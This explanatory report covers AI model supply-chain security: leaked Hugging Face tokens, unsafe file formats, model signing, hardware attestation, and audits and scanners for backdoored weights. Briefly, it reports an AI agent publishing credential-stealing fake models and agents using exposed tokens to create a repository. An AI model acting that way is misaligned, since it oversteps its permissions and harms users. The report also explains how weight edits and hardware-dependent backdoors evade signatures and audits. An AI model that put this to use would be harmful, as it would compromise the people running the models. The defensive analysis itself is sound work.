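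Warning the people affected would also be hard. *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* (Loupia, 2026) reports that anyone can download most of the models on the site without an account. Hugging Face would therefore have no reliable list of people to contact and would need to depend on public announcements.

The company's own investigation was an example of this dependence. Commercial models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone analysing an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in a version compressed by NVIDIA. There is no sign that anyone had tampered with it, but if someone had, the investigators would have been using a compromised tool to decode the attack.

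Hugging Face's head of public policy fears that repeated attacks could force open-source AI platforms to restrict access, Loupia reports. Restricting downloads would do little to protect the integrity of models, though, because that depends on limiting who can upload them.

### Tokens left in public

An earlier warning about write access came in late 2023, when the security company Lasso Security found more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face tokens in public code and files. More than 600 had write permissions, and some gave control of accounts belonging to the groups behind widely used models, including Meta's Llama 2 and EleutherAI's Pythia. Earlier that year, Mithril had to use a misspelled name to pass its edited model off as EleutherAI's. An attacker with a write token for EleutherAI's account could have uploaded a model under the real name.

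In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that intruders had reached some of the passwords and keys that users stored there. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that the company brought in outside specialists and informed the police and data protection authorities. A stolen key can be more useful to an attacker than the application it came from, because it may give access to an account that publishes models.

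Sometimes people hand over write access themselves. PromptRiskDB records an organisation-confusion case in which a company's employees uploaded private models to a Hugging Face organisation that looked like their employer's but belonged to a security researcher. As its owner, he could read and change every model they put there, and he replaced one with a version containing a program for controlling a computer remotely.

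The 14 credentials from July show that the problem Lasso described still existed. In May, OpenAI's agents had found six other exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this run was connected with the later break-in. Searching public files for forgotten keys is tedious for a person, but an agent can continue for as long as it is left running.

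### Model files that can run code

For years many developers saved models in pickle, a general-purpose file format of the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. An attacker can add an instruction to run another program, so loading the model can infect the computer even if the weights are unchanged.

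Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, dimensions, number format and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. The software that loads the file copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run.

This protection covers only the weight file. A model repository can also contain Python code, which some models need to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake models that an AI agent published in November 2026. If users had allowed the repository's code to run, it would have stolen their passwords and keys before their computers read any weights. One of the fakes had no weights. The code first stole keys from the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and those keys ended up in public. Hugging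 Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the researchers who found them saw no sign of any other victim.

Moving old models to the safer format created a new weakness. Hugging Face ran a service that converted them automatically and offered the result to the repository's owner through an official account. In February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over this service, then tamper with models as people converted them or propose changes to any repository on the site in the official account's name. Owners had good reason to trust these proposals, which appeared to come from Hugging Face and to make their models safer.

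A converted file can't have the same hash as the original, because the two formats arrange the data differently. An owner could still have checked the conversion by comparing the weights in the two files. Changing the format doesn't require any rounding, unlike the quantization that makes models smaller, so the weights should match exactly. But the owner would have to open the old file to compare them, and would need to do so on an isolated machine if its contents were in doubt.

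A valid safetensors file can still contain tampered weights. In the neuron from the first section, someone changed a weight from −1 to 1, which in a 16-bit format changes only the sign bit. The tampered file has the same length and the same opening list as the original, and is just as safe to load. The false fact in PoisonGPT and the seven edited neurons in the Lazarus model could also be stored in valid safetensors files. A scanner that looks for hidden programs would miss all of these changes, because they only alter numbers.

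Comparing the file's hash with the one on its download page wouldn't necessarily help either. The comparison can reveal a file that was damaged or changed on the way to the user, but if an attacker with write access uploads a new checkpoint, the page shows that checkpoint's hash and the two match. To detect the replacement, the user needs a hash or signature that the attacker couldn't replace along with the file.

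## Model signing: checking that a checkpoint is the one released

Model signing lets users reliably detect a checkpoint that was swapped after release, even if the hash on its download page was changed too, because an intruder can't forge the signature without the publisher's secret key. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adopted a standard format for model signatures, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. But most publishers don't sign their models, and a valid signature is no evidence that the weights were sound when the publisher signed them.

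### How one changed bit makes the check fail

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a changed file gives an unrelated one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, which people usually write as 64 characters. A hash of that length has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody could find a different file with the same hash by trial and error.

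Take a toy model with two files, each containing a single character. The weights file contains "0" and the settings file contains "a". The publisher lists the hashes of both. Someone then changes the "0" to "1", which flips exactly one bit in the usual way of storing text. These are the first eight characters of each hash:

| File | Hash in the publisher's list | Hash of the user's copy | Match |
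|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | ca978112 | ca978112 | Yes |
| Weights | 5feceb66 | 6b86b273 | No |

The same thing happens with a real checkpoint. Changing one weight from −1 to 1 flips one bit in a file of perhaps 140 gigabytes. Every benchmark score might stay the same, but the new hash would look nothing like the old one.

The list of hashes alone is no safer than the hash on a download page, since whoever swaps the file could rewrite the list too. As Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, a recorded hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, not that it was ever the right file. The publisher therefore signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker alters the list, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't make a valid new one without the private key.

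The signature and the list go into a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. One signature covers the whole list, which can include the settings, the chat template and the file that defines how the model splits text. Covering the chat template matters because an attacker can plant a backdoor there without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that worked because the publisher had signed only some of the files. Signing and checking the entire release would have stopped it, but that practice is rare on open model repositories.

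To verify a model, the user's software works through four steps, which CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, sets out:

1. Check that the signer is someone the user has decided to trust.
2. Check the signature on the list.
3. Compute the hash of every file on the user's disk.
4. Compare each result with the list, and reject the model if any of them differ.

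CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory. The second check would also detect tampering with the copy on the user's own server.

### What the public log adds

A publisher that signs its models with the same private key for years has to keep that key from being stolen the whole time. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the publisher doesn't need a permanent key. The developer or the training program proves its identity by logging in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.

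Sigstore also records each signature and certificate in a public log. The log entry lets users verify a model long after the certificate has expired, because it shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. The log also lets a company see everything that anyone has signed in its name. If the company has released 12 models this year and the log lists 13, it needs to find out where the extra one came from.

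A signing log makes it visible when a rogue insider signs a new model as the company's own release, but doesn't prevent it. The log only helps if the company reads it, and users may download the model before then. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it claims that monitoring the log stops insiders from passing off new models as the company's signed releases.

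### Who signs and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed models carry a badge, which the announcement illustrates with a page for Llama 3.1, a model developed by Meta. NVIDIA's signature on such a model shows that a user has the copy NVIDIA published. To know whether that copy matches Meta's release, someone would have to compare the two.

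IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that IBM signs all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. Google tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. In the prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, the site signs each model as the author uploads it, then verifies the signature and displays the result. The case study counts Kaggle among the major sites that have adopted the standard, but elsewhere calls the work there an experiment.

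Hugging Face has long had its own feature for signing commits, which are recorded changes to a repository. Hardly anyone used it in 2023, the most recent year with a good count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined about 2 million commits from that year in roughly 100,000 model repositories. Only 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face's website marked 296 of those as valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the others had failed, because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys and declined to share them. Without the keys, users had to rely on the site's own check, which gives little protection if someone has broken into the site.

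These figures predate the OpenSSF standard, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since, but the comparison with other repositories is still useful. On Maven Central, which distributes software for the programming language Java and has required signatures since 2005, 97.1% of files were signed. On Docker Hub, which had a dedicated signing tool but no requirement, only 1% of releases were signed, though every signature was valid. Publicity about attacks made no clear difference, even after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest through a software supplier. A better tool may therefore reduce mistakes, but a requirement is much more likely to get publishers to sign.

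NVIDIA may soon be able to require model signing on Hugging Face, which it agreed to buy for $12.9 billion in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised to improve the site's reliability and safety but didn't mention signing.

The number of users who verify signatures is unknown. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically checks that files match their expected hashes, but users have to install another program to check the signature, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. That program is Sigstore's model-signing, which IBM also tells its users to install. Its October 2025 version, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labeled "alpha", meaning an early version. Google's team hopes that training software will eventually sign and verify models without extra work by developers.

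### Where a valid signature can mislead

Signing works best against someone replacing a signed checkpoint in storage, on a mirror site or during the download, because the hashes no longer match. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to rule out this kind of change after a break-in. If most publishers had signed their models with keys kept outside Hugging Face, it could have verified those models automatically. Instead, it had to ask owners to review their own recent activity.

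The protection a signature gives depends on where the signing key is kept. If a site signs models at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, an attacker with a stolen account could probably get a valid signature in the owner's name. Automatic signing would still expose later changes to the stored file, but the publisher has to sign with an identity that the account doesn't control to guard against stolen accounts.

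Signing also doesn't detect changes made before the signature. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so any change made to the weights during those stages is signed too. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders put malicious code into the company's product before the company signed it. The attack is a better example of this problem than of leaked signing keys, for which CoSAI cites it. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, which shortens the period in which an insider can change the weights unnoticed. Signing at both points would not expose sabotage of the training itself, such as ByteDance alleges.

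Anyone who steals the publisher's private key can sign anything, and the signature will pass every verification step. The publisher can revoke the key, but only after noticing the theft. Short-lived certificates remove the need to store a long-lived key, but someone who takes over the account or automated system that requests them can still sign in the publisher's name, although the public log will contain evidence of it.

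A valid signature may also come from the wrong publisher. Mithril could have signed its edited model as "EleuterAI", without the "h", and the signature would have been valid. Users can detect an impostor from a signature only if they know which name to expect and compare it carefully. They should get that name from somewhere other than the model's page. IBM states the exact identity that Granite users should look for. NVIDIA tells users to download its public certificate from the same service that supplies the models, so an attacker who controlled the whole service might be able to replace both. A certificate saved on an earlier visit would be safer.

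Finally, users have to decide how to handle unsigned models. As long as nearly all models are unsigned, a missing signature won't alarm anyone, so an attacker has no need to forge one. A company can restrict its servers to models signed by publishers on an approved list, but it would then have to do without most models on Hugging Face, or inspect and sign them itself.

### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies

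Many people run a version of a model that has been fine-tuned, quantized or merged with other models. The developer's signature doesn't match any of these versions, and a failed check doesn't show whether the change was honest or tampering. Whoever makes the new version therefore has to sign it. For the signature to be useful, they also need to record which model they started from, its hash and what they did to it. For a merged model, the record has to identify every model that went into it.

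Few models have anything like this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had a label naming a base model. Some of the others were presumably new models with no base. The uploader types in the label, and nothing ties it to the weights.

A signature on a compressed model doesn't rule out tampering because, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, someone who plants a backdoor during compression can sign the result as validly as anyone else. The developer signs the original and whoever compresses it signs the copy, but neither signature shows that the copy came from the original. To establish that, another person has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

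Liu and Tsai checked whether this was possible for 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a format for running compressed models on personal computers. None recorded everything needed, partly because the test required a record of how the compression program was built, and the format has no field for that. For 148 of the models, the original weights and the other main inputs were probably still available.

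They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories, all by one publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they matched one file exactly. After adding two missing details, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor. The first detail was the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, and the second concerned rounding. Some processors multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round after each step, and the tiny differences can change the compressed weights. One build setting in the compression program removed this difference between the machines they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they evaluated.

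These results suggest that publishers could make compression verifiable with fairly little effort, at least for recent models. They would still have to supply the statistics that compression programs often use to decide which weights need the most precision. These statistics come from running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed them from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, and 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights changed.

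They also tested whether a verifier could accept small differences instead of requiring an exact match. The test could tell ordinary rounding from crude random tampering, unless the tampering was very slight, but a deliberate edit passed. Even an exact match shows only that the compression was faithful. If someone tampered with the original, the copy will contain the same tampering.

Repeated hashing and signing also take time, especially for models of a terabyte or more. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing the hashes on the GPU and arranging them in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it. If someone deliberately changes one of a model's 1,024 pieces, the software has to recompute 11 hashes instead of all 2,047. The tree would save time when fine-tuning affects a small part of the model, but almost none after compression,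 which changes nearly every weight.

### Hardware attestation

A signature check on a stored file can't show what a remote server is running. Hardware attestation is meant to partly fill this gap. A processor with a protected area hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the approved software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed result can include that hash too. Someone elsewhere can then compare the signed hashes with a list of approved ones before trusting the machine.

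Attestation could also help with compressed models. Instead of repeating the compression, a verifier could rely on a signed statement of which program ran on which inputs.

A recent proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest, uses attestation to control who can run a model. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a company that wants to run a provider's confidential model on its own machines. The provider releases the weights only to a machine that proves it is running the approved software. One changed measurement can reverse the decision, so the list of approved versions has to be revised with every software update.

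The proposal is mainly meant to keep weights secret, although the same evidence could help a user check that a server has loaded the right ones. In September 2026 its developer, OPAQUE, was still demonstrating it with synthetic evidence instead of statements from real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The demonstration could therefore test the rules for releasing a model but not the security of the hardware. There appear to be no public figures on how many AI services use attestation to check their weights.

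Attestation depends on the list of approved hashes, so it would not detect changes an insider made to a model before the company approved it. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the keys inside its chips are still secret.

A statement made at loading time can also become outdated, because bit flips like those GPUHammer caused, or other software, can change the weights later in memory. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, October 2026) described a laboratory test in which a malicious software module used ROME, the method behind PoisonGPT, to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory. The file on disk would still have passed a signature check. Their company, Stealthium, sells a monitor that traces each GPU operation to the code that requested it. The company says that ordinary security tools miss such attacks because those tools watch the main processor. It was still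 researching how to detect the weight changes themselves.

People who use a model through a website or an app can't verify its weights themselves, because they never receive the file. Sharif proposes, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), that services sign each answer in a way that ties it to a particular version of the model. According to the draft, no commercial service does this yet, so customers have to trust the operator about which weights produced an answer.

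## Weight audits, 2026: looking for tampering without a trusted copy

Most models aren't signed, and a signature can't rule out tampering that came before it. A weight audit looks for tampering in the weights themselves, which is easy with a trusted copy of the original. In November 2026, Lazarus and TrojanMaxxing both reported that AI agents could often detect edits without one. Both tested this only on edits their own researchers had made, and the best-known detector raises far too many false alarms to scan a whole repository.

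### Comparing with the original

An auditor who has the original model can subtract each of its weights from the corresponding weight in the suspect file to see which ones changed. Comparing hashes would also reveal a change, but not where it is. For a Lazarus edit to seven neurons in a model with 8 billion weights, about 86,000 differences would be non-zero, all in one layer. The auditor can find the change this way without knowing the trigger or the attacker's method, but working out what the change does is harder and requires separate work.

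The comparison is harder when the two files aren't supposed to match. Fine-tuning slightly adjusts most of a model's weights, and quantization rounds nearly all of them, so almost every weight differs even if nobody has tampered with the model. Zeng and colleagues still recommend that repositories compare each model with the base model its publisher names. They point out that fine-tuning and quantization change the weights broadly, while a backdoor like theirs makes large changes to a few weight vectors (lists of weights that each belong to a single neuron).

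Some invented figures show why the auditor should look at individual neurons. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and honest fine-tuning changes each one's weights by about 1%. Someone then edits seven of them, changing their weights by 200%. The average change in the layer is now

(11,993 × 1% + 7 × 200%) / 12,000 ≈ 1.1%

An auditor who looked only at the average change would see nothing odd. Sorting the neurons by the size of the change would put the seven at the top, with values 200 times as large as the rest.

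Zeng's team didn't measure how well this works, because it ran its detection tests without the original model. The pattern also fits some edits better than others. The method behind PoisonGPT changes a whole table of weights in one layer, and the largest TrojanMaxxing edit changed about 860,000 weights. An auditor should therefore look for any change concentrated in one part of the model, however many neurons it affects.

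An auditor can check a quantized model by quantizing the original with the same settings and comparing the results, if the publisher recorded those settings. The auditor also has to know which model is the original, and the label that names it may be missing or wrong.

### Asking an AI agent to inspect the weights

Zeng and colleagues used 217 checkpoints to test audits done without the original weights. They had edited 114 of these with Lazarus, 38 from each of their three base models. The other 103 were unedited public models, including the base models.

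The first auditors were two general-purpose AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each audit was a new session with one checkpoint and a two-hour limit. The auditor could read the weights and run the model, but had no information about the attack, the trigger or the location of any edit. It had to classify the checkpoint as tampered with, clean or undetermined. The last column of the table also includes four audits that failed.

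| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra detected 73% of the edits and wrongly flagged one clean model, but it never labeled any model clean. Opus did, and 47 of the models it labeled clean had been edited. When Microsoft announced the research, it said that frontier agents can identify anomalous weight edits. That is true of most of the edits in this test, but a "clean" label from Opus is weak reassurance. Opus gave that label to 41% of the edited models and 93% of the clean ones, so the label reduces the odds of tampering by only a little more than half.

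An earlier trial shows how easily a test like this can go wrong. One session of the older Claude Opus 5 examined an edited Nemotron model, and another examined the original. The first found all seven edited neurons and recovered the planted text. But the instructions for both sessions included an example that happened to name one of those neurons, so Zeng and colleagues don't count this as finding the edit unaided. The second session misinterpreted a strong internal signal of a kind that language models develop naturally.

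### A detector built from the agents' findings

Two-hour audits are slow, so the researchers turned the features the agents had examined into automatic checks. Two of the checks compare the sizes of a neuron's weight vectors with those of the other neurons in the layer. The other three are based on how Lazarus edits work, and one of them tests whether a neuron pushes the model strongly towards one word. A simple statistical model combines the five results into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint.

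The researchers fitted this detector to 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 clean.

| Checks used | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three based on how the edit works | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| Two based on the agents' audits | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

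The paper's headline figures come from the last row. Both rates are uncertain because there were so few checkpoints. The 95% intervals are about 77% to 98% for detection and 2% to 26% for false alarms.

Even these wide intervals may be too optimistic. The edited checkpoints used to test the detector came from the same three base models as those used to fit it, and often had the same trigger. The clean checkpoints came from a wider range of models. The detector may therefore have partly learned to distinguish those three models from the others, which would not help it detect edits in a different model. A better test would leave every version of one base model out of the fitting data.

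There is also a mathematical reason to expect a Lazarus edit to leave a mark. Each edited neuron has three weight vectors. Call their lengths *a*, *b* and *c*, where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let *h* be the length of the layer's input. The first two vectors each reduce the input to one number, no larger than *ah* and *bh*. The neuron multiplies these numbers, after a step that can only shrink the first, and uses the result to scale the third vector. Its push on the model's output is therefore at most

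*ah* × *bh* × *c* = *abch*²

An edit needs a strong push to make the model write a word it otherwise wouldn't, so the product *abc* can't be small. If *h* is 10 and the edit needs a push of 50, *abc* must be at least 0.5. If no ordinary neuron in the layer had a product above 0.3, an auditor could flag every neuron above 0.4 and find only the edited one. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for commands of several words, under stated conditions.

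Ordinary models also have neurons with unusually large or small weights, which makes tampering harder to identify in practice. One of the agents' two checks closely resembles this product. When used alone, that check flagged 29 of the 35 edited models but also 14 of the 31 clean ones.

### TrojanMaxxing's perfect score

Dabholkar and colleagues also had an AI agent audit the models they had backdoored. The agent could read the weights but couldn't run the model, and it had no clean copy, sample inputs or triggered images. It flagged every backdoored model and judged every clean one unedited.

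The researchers don't say how many models this involved. Their results list seven edited models, made from five originals. If the agent audited each of these twelve once, a perfect score would be encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty. At 95% confidence, detecting all seven edited models is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%, and raising no false alarms on the five clean ones is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 45%.

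The agent's notes are more informative than the score. In the tampered models, it found a few layers with isolated, unusually large weights, while the layers around them were smooth. It also found signals running through normally inactive parts of the network, and weights that favoured a particular output, such as "Safe", over its opposite. When it found large weights in a clean model, it checked whether they were a normal feature of the design before giving a verdict. A human expert could check this kind of evidence, which makes such an audit more useful than a bare probability.

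In both studies, the researchers tested their auditors only on the kind of edit they had made themselves. The general-purpose agents weren't told what to look for, so their results may carry over to other edits better than the fitted detector's, but neither team tested this. Nobody has reported how any of these auditors would do on a model like PoisonGPT, which contains one false fact and has no trigger or planted command. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors would escape every efficient test. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise users to treat an audit as evidence, and want repositories to state that passing one doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

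### How many alarms are true

A detector that catches 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flags 9.7% of clean ones may seem accurate enough to trust. Whether its alarms are usually right depends on how common tampering is. If *r* is the share of checkpoints that someone has tampered with, the share of alarms that are true is

0.914*r* / (0.914*r* + 0.097(1 − *r*))

The table applies this to 100,000 checkpoints, using the unrounded rates.

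| Share tampered with | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 9,668 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 914 | 9,581 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,143 | 8,710 | 51% |

When tampering is rare, nearly all checkpoints are clean, so falsely flagging a tenth of them produces far more false alarms than true ones. The small test sample doesn't change this conclusion. Even at the most favourable ends of both intervals, 98% detection and 2% false alarms, fewer than 5% of alarms would be true if one checkpoint in 1,000 were tampered with.

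Nobody knows what share of models has been tampered with. No attacker is publicly known to have distributed a model with edited weights, so one in 1,000 may well be too high for a public repository, in which case an even smaller share of alarms would be true. One in ten is more realistic for models already under suspicion, such as those whose owners' write tokens have leaked.

### What follows for a repository

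Zeng and colleagues recommend that repositories scan every model they host and show the result before anyone downloads the model. The detector was built for language models of a certain design, so it wouldn't work on all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. If it did, and one in 1,000 were tampered with, it would correctly flag about 2,990 and wrongly flag about 316,000. At an hour each, checking the false alarms would take 160 people a year. About 280 tampered models would pass, and users might trust them more because they had passed.

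A warning label on a tenth of all honest models would also be unfair to their publishers, and users would soon learn to ignore the label. A repository would do better to keep the first result private and use it to decide which models to examine further.

A second test with few false alarms would help a lot. Suppose GPT-6 Astra audited all 319,000 flagged models as accurately as it did in the experiment. About 2,200 tampered models and 3,100 clean ones would still be flagged, so roughly two alarms in five would be true. This estimate assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently, which is doubtful because both use the same weights. The estimate also relies on a false-alarm rate based on a single mistake in 103 audits, and the true rate could be as high as 5%. The second stage would also take a lot of computing time, at up to two hours per audit.

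The detector's threshold could also be stricter. In the experiment, it flagged any checkpoint it rated more likely edited than not. It ranked checkpoints better than its results at that threshold suggest, giving the edited checkpoint the higher score in about 98% of all possible pairs of one edited and one clean test checkpoint. A repository could therefore flag only the highest-scoring checkpoints, which would reduce false alarms but miss more edits.

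When a model's base is named, it is better to start by comparing the two files. The auditor looks at what has changed, so neurons that were already unusual in the base don't cause false alarms.

### What follows for a single buyer

A company choosing one model is in a much easier position. If it first puts the chance of tampering at one in 1,000, an alarm raises this to a little under 1%. The model is still probably clean, but the company can respond in an afternoon by getting another copy from the official publisher and comparing the two files, or by choosing a different model.

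If the company starts by assuming a one in ten chance of tampering, perhaps because an unknown account uploaded the model, an alarm raises that chance to about one in two. Few companies would then use the model to run an agent with access to their systems.

Passing the test lowers the probability of tampering from one in ten to about one in 100, or from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. These figures hold only for edits like those in the experiment. The detector might miss far more edits of an unfamiliar kind, and a pass would then be much weaker evidence against tampering.

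Zeng's team also advises buyers to ask the vendor which base model it used, what it changed and what audits it has done. If the vendor truthfully names the base model, the buyer can compare the model with the original, which gives much stronger evidence than any of these detectors. A high download count is no substitute, because a popular model can also have been tampered with.

### Scanners for trained backdoors

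Other detectors published in 2026 look for backdoors that a model learned from poisoned training data. Microsoft introduced one such scanner, for open-weight language models, in February. Detection matters because further training often doesn't remove such a backdoor, as Anthropic has shown for several kinds of safety training.

According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, earlier methods often needed labelled examples of the backdoor, knowledge of what the attacker wanted, or a new model trained for comparison. A buyer would rarely have any of these. Microsoft's approach relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The trade site AI News explains that such a model, given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, often writes out some of those examples, including the trigger.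 The auditor can then test the trigger.

A Lazarus or TrojanMaxxing model has no poisoned training data to repeat, so this part of the scanner would have nothing to recover. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft identified three warning signals. The others might still be useful, but the scanner's results on trained backdoors may not apply to direct edits.

Several groups have concentrated on LoRA add-ons. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. It leaves the model's own weights unchanged and produces a small file of extra weights to add to them. Many people download these files from strangers. They are convenient to audit because the file contains the entire change to the model, so the auditor can see what changed without having the original.

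*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examined 400 clean add-ons and 100 poisoned ones without running any model. It reports 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 2%. The low false-positive rate is the more impressive figure, because a detector that called every file in that mix clean would be 80% accurate. Even so, the rate would be too high for a large repository. If one add-on in 1,000 were poisoned and the detector caught every one, a 2% false-positive rate would mean that only about one alarm in 21 was true.

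In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (16 November 2026), the security company CrowdStrike described a two-stage method for finding backdoored LoRA models before a company deploys them. Using two stages is a sensible way to address the base-rate problem if the second stage corrects most of the first stage's false alarms. Like the study of 500 add-ons, this work covers backdoors introduced by training, so it provides no evidence about edits made by hand or by an agent.

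### The same weights on two machines

*Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that behaved differently on two machines even though its weights were the same. Most audits assume that this won't happen. CertiK's researchers connected an open-weight model to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and typed the greeting "hello Mr Andersen". The model opened the Calculator program when it ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100.

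The weight files on the two machines had the same hash, and the model contained no instruction to check which device it was on. Codex had permission to run commands in both cases. But the two machines treat some extremely small numbers differently in arithmetic, and CertiK had trained the model so that this discrepancy decided whether it asked for the command. Opening a calculator is harmless, but the same permission would have let the model run other programs.

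The file was the same on both machines, so a signature would have been valid on both. An auditor who tested the model only on the A100 could have typed the greeting that set off the hidden behaviour and seen a normal answer. This matters for audits like those by Astra and Opus, which could run the model as well as read its weights. It matters less for an audit that only reads the weights, because the result is the same on any machine. Nobody has reported whether such an audit would detect this backdoor.

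CertiK advises auditing a model where it will run, which means using the same type of chip, software and number format. A repository can't test millions of models on every combination its users might have, so results from its own servers may not hold on someone's laptop. The buyer knows which machine the model will run on and can repeat the tests there before giving the model access to anything important. A later change to the hardware or software that runs the model is a reason to test it again.
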